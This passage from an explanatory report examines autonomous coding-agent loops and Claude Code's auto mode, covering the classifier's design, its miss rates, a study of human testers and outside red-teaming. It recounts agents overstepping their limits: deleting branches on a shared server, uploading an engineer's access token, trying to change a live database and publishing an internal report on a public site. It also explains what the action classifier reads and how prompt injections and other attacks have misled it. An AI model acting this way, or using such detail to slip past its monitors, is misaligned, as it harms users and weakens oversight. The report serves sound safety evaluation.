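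The commands differ mainly in what decides that the work is finished. In Codex, the goal text serves as both the prompt and the test of completion, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, and Codex itself judges whether it has met the goal. In Claude Code, a second, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met or impossible. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that this model cannot run commands or open files. It can catch an agent that stops too early, but it cannot independently check the test results Claude reports.

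| Loop | Context between rounds | Who decides that the work is done | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntley's script | Reset | The person watching | None |
| Anthropic's plugin | Kept | The agent, by printing a phrase | A count of rounds, if the user sets one |
| Codex `/goal` | Kept | The agent | A token budget, if the user sets one |
| Claude Code `/goal` | Kept | A second model | A clause in the goal, if the user writes one |

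Claude Code's optional limit is weaker than the plugin's in one respect, because the plugin counts rounds, while `/goal` relies on the second model's judgment. The user adds words such as "or stop after 20 turns", and the second model judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached that point. Claude Code also stops by itself if Claude goes several turns without using a tool, and it clears the goal when the account runs out of credit.

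Anthropic also keeps the goal separate from permissions. In Manual mode, Claude still asks before actions that the user hasn't already allowed. Anthropic recommends auto mode for unattended goals, explaining that "auto mode removes per-tool prompts, and `/goal` removes per-turn prompts." A reviewer who examined each feature alone could miss that together they let Claude work with nobody present.

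Smaller companies have added goal commands too. Command Code's *Work Towards an Objective With /goal* describes one that works from fresh context, as Huntley recommends, and ends only after an independent check.

### From one agent to many

Huntley advised against running several agents that talk to each other, which he expected to be "a red hot mess". Others tried it anyway, including his former colleague Steve Yegge. On New Year's Eve 2025, Yegge published Gas Town, a system for directing many coding agents at once, and told people not to use it. Huntley then released the code of his own system, Loom, and similarly warned other people not to use it.

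Six months later, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) listed "dynamic workflows", a research preview that can start hundreds of agents, among Claude Code's features. The link to Gas Town is much weaker than the one between the Ralph loop and its plugin, though the order of events is similar. Anthropic credits Huntley in the plugin's README but doesn't mention Gas Town in the article. It may simply have extended a feature it already had, since coding agents could start their own helpers well before Gas Town. Huntley's prompts for CURSED, for example, allowed up to 500 at a time for most work and up to 1,000 for writing the language's standard libraries.

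In the article's example combining these features, Claude checks a feedback channel for bug reports every hour and keeps going until it has dealt with and answered each one. Several agents try out fixes, and auto mode lets the routine run "without stopping to ask for permission". Other people write the bug reports, so someone could hide a prompt injection in one. Anthropic advises trying a large workflow on a small piece of work first, but as a way to estimate token use.

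### Who reviewed the plugin

A search found no published safety test of the plugin or either goal command. Both companies may have run tests they haven't published.

Someone examined the plugin's code before its public release. According to change notes mirrored by GitCode, the plugin moved from an internal marketplace to a public one, so at least some staff had access first. The same change removed a flaw that could have let crafted input run commands on the user's computer. The notes list Claude as co-author and name no reviewer. They cover faults in the script, but not what an agent might do unsupervised overnight.

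About two months later, Anthropic fixed two conflicts between the plugin and Claude Code's protections. A security check was rejecting the plugin's start-up commands because they contained line breaks, and a badly written permission rule blocked the plugin when users gave it a task. These bugs may explain why Horthy could run it only with permission prompts off. If so, they unintentionally gave users a reason to turn on bypass mode, and testing the plugin with the default settings would probably have revealed the problem, unless the checks were newer than the plugin.

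The README mostly warns about loops that never end. Anthropic tells users to always set a maximum number of rounds, which it calls the "primary safety mechanism", but the default is unlimited. It also advises against using the plugin for design decisions or for fixing live systems. The README doesn't mention sandboxes, prompt injection or which permission mode to use. VentureBeat passed on advice to run loops in a disposable virtual machine, but it also said the plugin was strictly bound by token limits and concluded that Anthropic had proved the loop could be safe. The plugin has no token limit, and its documentation contains no such proof.

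Anthropic now has a fairly thorough review for plugins that outside developers submit to its directory. Under its rules as of December 2026, software checks each version against the directory's requirements and scans it for security problems, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination. Some findings hold a version until a human reviewer clears it. By default, an Anthropic reviewer also has to publish each version that passes, so Anthropic can delay a release. Developers can appeal a refusal.

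It is unclear whether the Ralph plugin went through anything similar. The rules describe submissions a year after its release, and Anthropic's *Claude Code Plugins Directory* keeps plugins by the company's own staff in a separate folder from outsiders' plugins. The questions for developers cover personal data, outside services and users under 18, but not how long the plugin lets an agent run without a person. A loop that works exactly as described could pass a scan for hidden behaviour and still be dangerous in the wrong setting.

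The user makes the last check before installing a plugin. Anthropic shows what the plugin will add, including any hooks, and tells users to read this first. Plugins from the official marketplace update automatically by default, so the code may change after the user's check. In the community marketplace, Anthropic ties each listing to one version of the code, and automatic updates are off by default.

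An organisation can disable hooks for its staff, which stops both the plugin and Claude Code's `/goal`. That setting does not affect Huntley's original loop, which runs in the shell, outside Claude Code.

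## Auto mode in Claude Code: how it replaced skipped approvals

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and many turned the prompts off by running the agent in bypass mode. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for those who had turned them off. In March 2026, the company published the design and the results of three tests in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and was unusually frank about how often the feature fails.

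### Why people skipped approvals

Anthropic at first thought permission prompts were workable because most Claude Code users were developers who could tell what a command would do. But within weeks, users developed approval fatigue.

The 93% figure alone doesn't prove that people were careless. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a developer who read every prompt closely might approve just as many. Testing whether people still notice danger requires showing them dangerous requests and counting the approvals. Anthropic did not report such a test until August 2026, when *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* described one with 1,053 paid testers.

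New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found that experienced users approved automatically about twice as often as new ones, but also stopped the agent mid-task more often. They were watching for it to go off track instead of checking each step, which only works for someone who is at the screen and can tell when that happens.

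Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox, which it introduced in October 2025 in *Beyond permission prompts*. The operating system lets the agent's commands change files only in the working folder and reach only approved network addresses. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open network access could send a stolen key to an attacker, and one that could change any file could break out of the sandbox. Commands run without prompts inside these limits, and Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer prompts.

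The sandbox didn't suit everyone. Somebody has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs, and work on a company's database or deployment system requires access that a sandbox blocks.

Bypass mode needs no configuration. Anthropic provides the flag for use in containers and virtual machines without internet access, where a mistake can't affect anything valuable. Users worked around approval prompts by running it on ordinary computers that held real files and passwords. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the few protections that remain. Claude Code still obeys any blocks the user has written and asks before deleting critical folders. A dialog asking the user to accept responsibility appears only on first use.

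Anthropic knew from an internal log that its agents could go further than users intended while trying to help. The agents had deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and exceed what the user authorised, make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, follow a prompt injection, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned auto mode for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing, but blocking a dangerous action helps whatever the cause.

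In the March design, Claude Code sorts each action in this order:

1. It allows tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review later in the version history.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

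Auto mode also suspends broad rules the user wrote earlier, such as one allowing every Python command. Otherwise the commands most able to do damage would never reach the classifier.

In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works from fixed instructions and three lists that customers can edit: what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. By default it trusts only the project's own repository. More than twenty default rules block actions such as leaking data, disabling logs, running untrusted code and interfering with other people's jobs. Under the instructions, anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question like "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an order.

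The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer and is told to block when in doubt. Most actions pass, but if the model flags one, it reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before answering.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something, and the tool output because it can carry prompt injections. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier everything, but it did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the chosen version is that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier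 can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

The agent does read the tool output, so a separate scan checks it first. If the output looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the scan adds a warning before passing the output on.

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in all, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. In the March version, the run ended at that point if no user was present.

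### "Clean up old branches"

One of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its incident log, starts with the request "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's version history. Developers keep local branches on their own computers and remote ones on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them.

The agent first lists the remote branches. Listing changes nothing, so this should go through quickly, and the scan checks the list for hidden instructions before the agent reads it. The agent then writes a shell command to delete every remote branch that matches a pattern. This command affects things outside the project folder, so it goes to the classifier.

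The classifier now has the user's four words and the delete command but not the list, so it can't check which branches are old or who made them. The first stage should flag a mass deletion, and the second evaluates whether the user authorised it. The classifier blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

The agent might then ask the user which branches to delete. If the user names some, the classifier receives that message and can allow a command that deletes only those branches. If the agent keeps trying to delete the whole set, Claude Code brings in the user after the third refusal in a row.

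Claude Code would have deleted the branches without a prompt in bypass mode. In Manual mode, the user would have seen the delete command in a prompt first, quite possibly after approving dozens of harmless ones.

### What the March tests measured

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The overeager actions came from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

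| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real staff actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by cutting false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 actions. It also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. Anthropic describes these as "a few more", but the miss rate rises more than 2.5-fold on overeager actions and more than threefold on data leaks. The tradeoff may still be sensible, because people would probably go back to bypass mode if the check stopped one harmless action in twelve.

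If false alarms came at random at a rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the limit of 20 blocks. In practice they probably come in clusters. If a company's servers aren't on the trusted list, the classifier may block the same harmless step repeatedly until someone adds them.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It rests on few cases, though. Nine misses out of 52 make 17.3%, and a standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

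(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. For the data leaks, 57 misses in 1,000 attempts give a much narrower interval of 4.4% to 7.3%, but those attempts were synthetic.

The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic could not include overeager actions that nobody had noticed, and the classifier might also miss those more often. The company also used the 52 cases to tune the first stage and choose what the classifier should read, which tends to inflate the final score. The count of nine is inferred from the percentage. The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions out of 52, so at least that figure can't come from a simple count. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

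In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. The company tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The branch example requires the same kind of judgment, so auto mode will sometimes get similar requests wrong.

### Who gains and who loses

Anthropic calls auto mode "a substantial improvement" for people who skip permissions, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. The company also warns against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

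If the 17% figure is right, auto mode lets through 17 of every 100 overeager actions, while bypass mode lets through all 100. A careful person who catches 95 would let through 5, and a tired one who catches half would let through 50. Auto mode would therefore be safer than any person who catches fewer than 83%. As of March, Anthropic had published nothing showing how many of its users fall below that rate.

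Miss rates also don't account for how much the agent does. Anthropic offered auto mode so that people could start a large task and walk away. Suppose the tired reviewer switches to auto mode and gives the agent four times as much work, with the same share of bad actions. The agent now attempts 400 bad actions, and auto mode lets through 68, compared with 50 before.

People who already used bypass mode inside an isolated container gain less, because the container limits the damage. At launch, Anthropic recommended isolation for auto mode too. In May it described auto mode as a layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". By September, when auto mode was already the default on three plans, the documentation listed the required isolation as "None" and presented a sandbox as extra protection. Anthropic had improved the classifier in the meantime, but its advice on isolation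 is still noticeably weaker.

Some users kept skipping approvals after auto mode was introduced. In August, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Willison told Wu in July that he still mostly used bypass mode and felt "incredibly guilty about it". He had begun to make auto mode his default about three weeks earlier, but said he didn't understand it well enough to know how safe it was.

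### Who reviewed it before release

Auto mode became public on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers, who had to switch it on. Anthropic's staff had been using it since January, seven to twelve weeks earlier. The alignment and safeguards teams took part in the work, but Wu didn't say whether they could have stopped the release.

No public evidence shows that anyone outside Anthropic tested auto mode before that date. The March article names no outside tester, and Wu gave no dates for the red-teaming that Anthropic commissioned. In August, Anthropic named two outside testers, Trajectory Labs and Apollo Research. Trajectory Labs tested versions from July. Apollo's two-week pilot is undated, but it probably came after the release too, because after Apollo's attacks Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the repository, which the March description of the design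 doesn't mention.

Eleven days after the release, Ji, Li and colleagues published *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), which they called the first independent evaluation. The paper reported a far higher miss rate on tasks they had deliberately made ambiguous.

The March article also differs from the software that people received. Anthropic wrote that the classifier checks a task before the agent hands it to a helper agent. But according to Anthropic's later documentation, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.178 checked the helper's actions and finished work, not the task. An outside reviewer who relied on the article would have wrongly believed that auto mode already checked the task.

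Anthropic has since changed much of the system. By September the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and also read the user's CLAUDE.md file, and runs with no user present continued after repeated blocks. Anthropic has added dozens of block rules but loosened others. For example, auto mode now usually allows the agent to send changes straight to a project's main branch, which it used to block. The March miss rates therefore don't describe the current product. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November.

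### Similar modes in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex about a month after auto mode and for much the same reasons. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also has a mode called Auto-review. All three products let routine actions through and send the rest to a model, but they differ in which actions are treated as routine and in what the model reads.

| | Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
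|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Safe tools and edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox allows | Actions on the user's list, and those that can run in a sandbox |
| What the reviewing model reads | User messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's visible updates and tool output | The action, the current request and the user's custom instructions |
| When it turns to the user | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in all | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, or when the agent asks | When the reviewing model chooses to ask |

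Most Codex actions stay inside the sandbox and don't need review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted someone. Instead, the reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped for the user after the other three.

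OpenAI's reviewer could check which branches are old before deciding whether to allow a deletion, because it reads tool output and can run read-only checks. It also reads text that an attacker may have written, which Anthropic's classifier never receives. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer may refuse again.

OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, while Anthropic's missed 17% of real ones. These rates don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because the test cases differ and Anthropic's sample of 52 leaves a margin of error wide enough to include 9.7%. A week after the release, while still working on fixes, OpenAI's team reported that red-teaming by people and by AI had found ways to mislead the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately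 hides its intentions. They name no outside tester.

Outsiders can inspect OpenAI's reviewer more easily than Anthropic's classifier, because OpenAI publishes the reviewer's code and policy. Anthropic gives users a command that prints the classifier's default rules.

Cursor tries a user's list of allowed actions first, then the sandbox, and then the classifier, as Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* explains. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends this setup as the safest useful one for most people. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures show that the mode rarely interrupts people, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions get through. By June 2026, Cursor's documentation described Auto-review as the default and its checks as best-effort guardrails, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor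 Docs* (2026).

Some Cursor users may turn on Auto-review without meaning to. In a forum thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user complained that the setting kept changing back to Auto-review. A reply explained that the command approval card has an "Enable Auto-review" box, ticked by default, and that clicking "Run" with the box ticked changes the mode. Someone who approves prompts without reading them can therefore give up the remaining ones by accident. Claude Code later added an option to its prompts that approves the command and switches to auto mode, but the user has to select it.

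## Making auto mode the default: the tests and who ran them

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. People previously had to choose auto mode, in which a classifier approves commands. The change made it the default for everyone on those plans who had never picked a mode.

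Customers who use Claude Code through an Enterprise plan, a cloud provider or Anthropic's API (its interface for developers) kept the old default at first so their administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to include them within about a month but took seven weeks. In Claude Code's release notes for 28 September, Anthropic (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan and provider. On 22 October, the company announced in a notice added to its August article that most of the other Claude apps would follow the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

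Anthropic published its main test results in the August announcement, so outsiders had seven days to examine them. It also gave the standard for its decision, which was whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and it had spent several months testing this. That standard suits an autonomy feature better than the retention bar Wu described, because it measures harm directly. But Anthropic didn't say whether it had set the standard before seeing the results, or who could have stopped the release.

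### Whom the default affected

People who had set bypass mode through a start-up flag or a saved setting stayed in it, though some with a saved setting got a one-time offer to switch. The default therefore mainly moved people who were still getting permission prompts. Auto mode could be worse for those who reviewed the prompts carefully, so Anthropic needed evidence that few people did.

Its usage data, mostly from June 2026, point that way. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. These rates don't measure the same thing, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. Still, the 39% suggests that people do read a plan, which comes once, before the work starts. It also suggests asking people fewer and better questions as another remedy, close to what Trębacz and colleagues recommended. Anthropic published no test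 comparing that remedy with auto mode.

Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It's unclear whether these are shares of only the users with a rule or of all users, so either about 24% or 48% of users had in effect allowed every shell command. Auto mode is stricter than Manual mode for these people, because it suspends such broad rules.

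Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% is hard to interpret because it combines a drastic step, using bypass mode, with what may be a very small one.

### The study of 1,053 testers

None of these figures measures whether people notice danger. To test that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions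 on the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. This gap is too large to be due to chance. The testers and auto mode disagreed about 806 commands, and auto mode was right about 800 of them.

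Testers also did badly on the 116 commands that auto mode missed, refusing six of them (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Having a person review what the classifier allowed would have added little, raising the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Perhaps some commands look harmless to both people and models, but Anthropic hasn't published the commands, so outsiders can't check this.

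Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the study can't show how much care varies between people. The result would look the same whether every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing or one tester in seven always noticed and the others never did. In the second case, the default takes prompts away from a sizeable minority who use them well. Even those people would have lost little protection in this study, because auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused.

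The testers probably read the prompts less carefully than developers working on their own projects would, because they had no files of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish the session. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The catch rate for such developers is probably above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times that figure to match auto mode on these commands.

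The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue that Anthropic has published. But people who reach 50 prompts may differ from those who don't, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command came at a random point.

Fatigue within the session also explains only part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even when fresh. They may have stopped reading such prompts long before, in their normal work, or they may not have understood what the commands would do. If they didn't understand, sending them fewer prompts wouldn't help much.

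The test design may also have favored the classifier. When the classifier made mistakes in March, it usually assumed the user had given an approval they hadn't. A dangerous command inserted into a tester's session would rarely cause that mistake, because the tester probably hadn't asked for anything like it. The study also doesn't cover false alarms. Anthropic gave no new false-alarm rate in August, although it had changed the classifier considerably since reporting a rate of 0.4% in March.

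As with the March miss rates, the benefit also depends on how much more work people give the agent. Testers let through 910 commands and auto mode let through 116, so an agent in auto mode could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more got through than with testers reviewing. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The amount of work has probably grown much less, since people using auto mode on Team and Enterprise plans produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These people chose the mode themselves, so they may have been more productive anyway.

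Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. A study that swaps a single command can't detect mistakes that asking a question would have prevented.

### Apollo Research's attacks on the classifier

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot in which it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had worked. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

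After the changes, auto mode caught about half of these unseen attacks that it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic gives overall miss rates of 12% before the changes and 7% after, but they cover the shared and unseen attacks together. As a rough estimate for the unseen attacks alone, if auto mode had first missed 12 in every 100, it would now miss about six of those and about two of the other 88, a miss rate of nearly 8%.

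That is close to the combined figure, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic saw. But the same team wrote both sets, and attackers with other methods might do better. Anthropic warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% is not the miss rate in real use. It doesn't report whether the stronger classifier also blocks more harmless work.

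Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (13 July 2026) confirms that Anthropic carried out the recommendations but gives no miss rates. Apollo says its goal for the pilot was to develop its own testing method. The paper is most useful on the design problems that remain. One is deciding when a user has really authorised an action, which the classifier got wrong in March. Another is when to step in. Checking when the agent first writes a risky change may stop harmless work, but waiting until the change is about to run leaves fewer chances to catch it.

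Apollo wants to repeat such tests periodically, for example whenever a developer releases a new version of its check, because those releases don't coincide with new models. That would suit a product that changes as fast as Claude Code. Apollo sells Watcher, an oversight tool for agents, and used its post to look for more clients, so it has a commercial interest in this kind of work.

### Trajectory Labs' prompt injections

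Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a separate test of prompt injection. The firm wrote or collected 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, making 720 attempts per model and mode. In real use, a successful attack would have had an irreversible result, such as data theft, financial fraud or the capture of a password. The test used the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July.

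No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) with Auto-review and in 137 (19.03%) in Full Access mode.

The comparison with bypass mode matters more for judging auto mode itself. Even in bypass mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so this test provides little evidence of what the classifier and its companion scan add. Codex's Auto-review had a larger measurable effect, cutting successful attacks by more than two-thirds, but the total remained much higher than for Anthropic's models.

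Anthropic similarly advises readers to treat the results mainly as a measurement of the models, because Trajectory Labs connected every agent to the browser with its own software and left out the safeguards in the companies' browser products. It also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the article came out, which could change the comparison.

The 720 attempts, all unsuccessful, also provide less evidence than 720 independent tests would, because they repeat 72 scenarios ten times each. A cautious calculation therefore counts each scenario once. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar scenarios that would work is 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4%.

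Even this limit covers only attacks like those in the test, which were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. If Claude models share weaknesses, that made the test harder for them than for OpenAI's model. But someone attacking Claude Code today would optimise against the current version.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every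 severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures come from real work, so they usefully complement the tester study, but they support a weaker conclusion than Anthropic draws because users were not assigned to modes at random. In May and June people chose auto mode themselves, and those who did may have been more experienced or have used it for safer jobs.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions (both figures are invented). Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the reverse of the published pattern. Auto mode would look worse overall if its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. That could happen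 just because they run longer, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Anthropic also gave three examples of dangerous actions that auto mode had blocked while its own staff were using Claude. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic did not list any harmful actions that auto mode had let through.

### Who paid, chose and published

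Outside organisations had a real part in this evidence, but Anthropic decided which figures to release.

| Evidence | Who ran it | Who paid | Who chose the cases | Who published the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester study | A research vendor, not named | Anthropic | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Attacks on the classifier | Apollo Research | Not stated | Apollo Research | Anthropic |
| Prompt injections | Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | Trajectory Labs | Anthropic |
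| Flagged sessions | Anthropic, with a model as grader | Anthropic | Anthropic's safety systems | Anthropic |

A result isn't wrong just because the developer paid for it, and both red-teaming firms kept some attacks secret from Anthropic, which is good practice. The selection of results is a bigger worry. Anthropic wrote that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but of the published results, only those from the tester study and the flagged sessions compare auto mode with people. The Apollo figures compare two versions of the classifier, and the Trajectory Labs figures compare models and modes. Anthropic mentions its internal red-teaming but gives no results.

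Anthropic also didn't discuss the much higher miss rate that Ji, Li and colleagues reported in April. That rate may be out of date, because the classifier had changed since then. Repeating their test on the August version would have been an obvious way to find out.

Apollo's work led to fixes before auto mode became the default. Neither Anthropic nor Apollo says that Apollo had the right to delay the release if those fixes had failed.

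### Business administrators as reviewers

Administrators had more power over auto mode than the outside testers did. In March, a Team plan's administrator had to approve auto mode before anyone there could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. From August, Anthropic gave Team members auto mode unless an administrator had chosen another default or turned it off, so an administrator who did nothing no longer blocked it.

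Administrators who do act have fairly strong controls: they can set another starting mode for everyone or disable auto mode completely. Since version 2.1.251, disabling it also takes running sessions out of auto mode. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, sessions start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, but staff can still switch to auto mode.

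Vorwerck's article shows what a business can do with these controls, but Anthropic picked the companies, and all of them like the feature. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, started building something similar. His version sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

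Nuro's engineers ban the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but approves each step himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company that gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Garner also records how its agents behave, and Magnussen said letting everyone build their own workflows without such records would be "very dangerous".

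Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks every command by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Gusto also sends its agents' connections to outside tools through a controlled gateway. Auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

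These companies therefore use a more restricted version of auto mode than a new subscriber gets. A freelancer on the Pro plan can copy most of the settings but has no platform team to choose them.

### The case for the ordinary user, and outside criticism

Anthropic mainly argues that auto mode should be compared with what ordinary users do. Wu told Willison in July that, for prompt injection and data theft, the risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". This comparison makes sense for a default, because a default applies to people who haven't made a choice, and careful reviewers can switch back to Manual mode.

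The argument is weaker on the size of the possible loss, because an average counts a deleted scratch file and a leaked customer database as one miss each. Anthropic accepts part of this point, since it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. But the default applies whether or not a user is doing that kind of work, so this recommendation only helps users who read it.

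Willison responded the day after the announcement. He fully accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Prompt injection worried him more than accidents. As an example, he described a software package whose ordinary-looking set-up instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package, and he didn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent that. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026 and said he would love to be proved wrong.

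Hall was milder, advising people to build some trust in coding agents before relying on auto mode. Hall also contrasted Anthropic's new default with OpenAI's decision, at one point, to keep its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 out of its own automatic mode as a precaution.

Later in August, Rehberger, who had earlier reported the flaw behind the Cowork file theft, described an attack on auto mode. He said it worked 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The post includes no reply from Anthropic. Willison corrected the post on 30 August after a reader pointed out that Claude never followed malicious instructions in this attack, so it wasn't a classic prompt injection. This helps explain how the attack could work so often when Trajectory Labs had recorded no successful attacks. The firm had tested whether hidden instructions could mislead the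 agent, which is only one way to attack it.

Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in a sandbox or virtual machine with limited network access and no access to passwords or keys. Willison agreed.

### Changes after the tests

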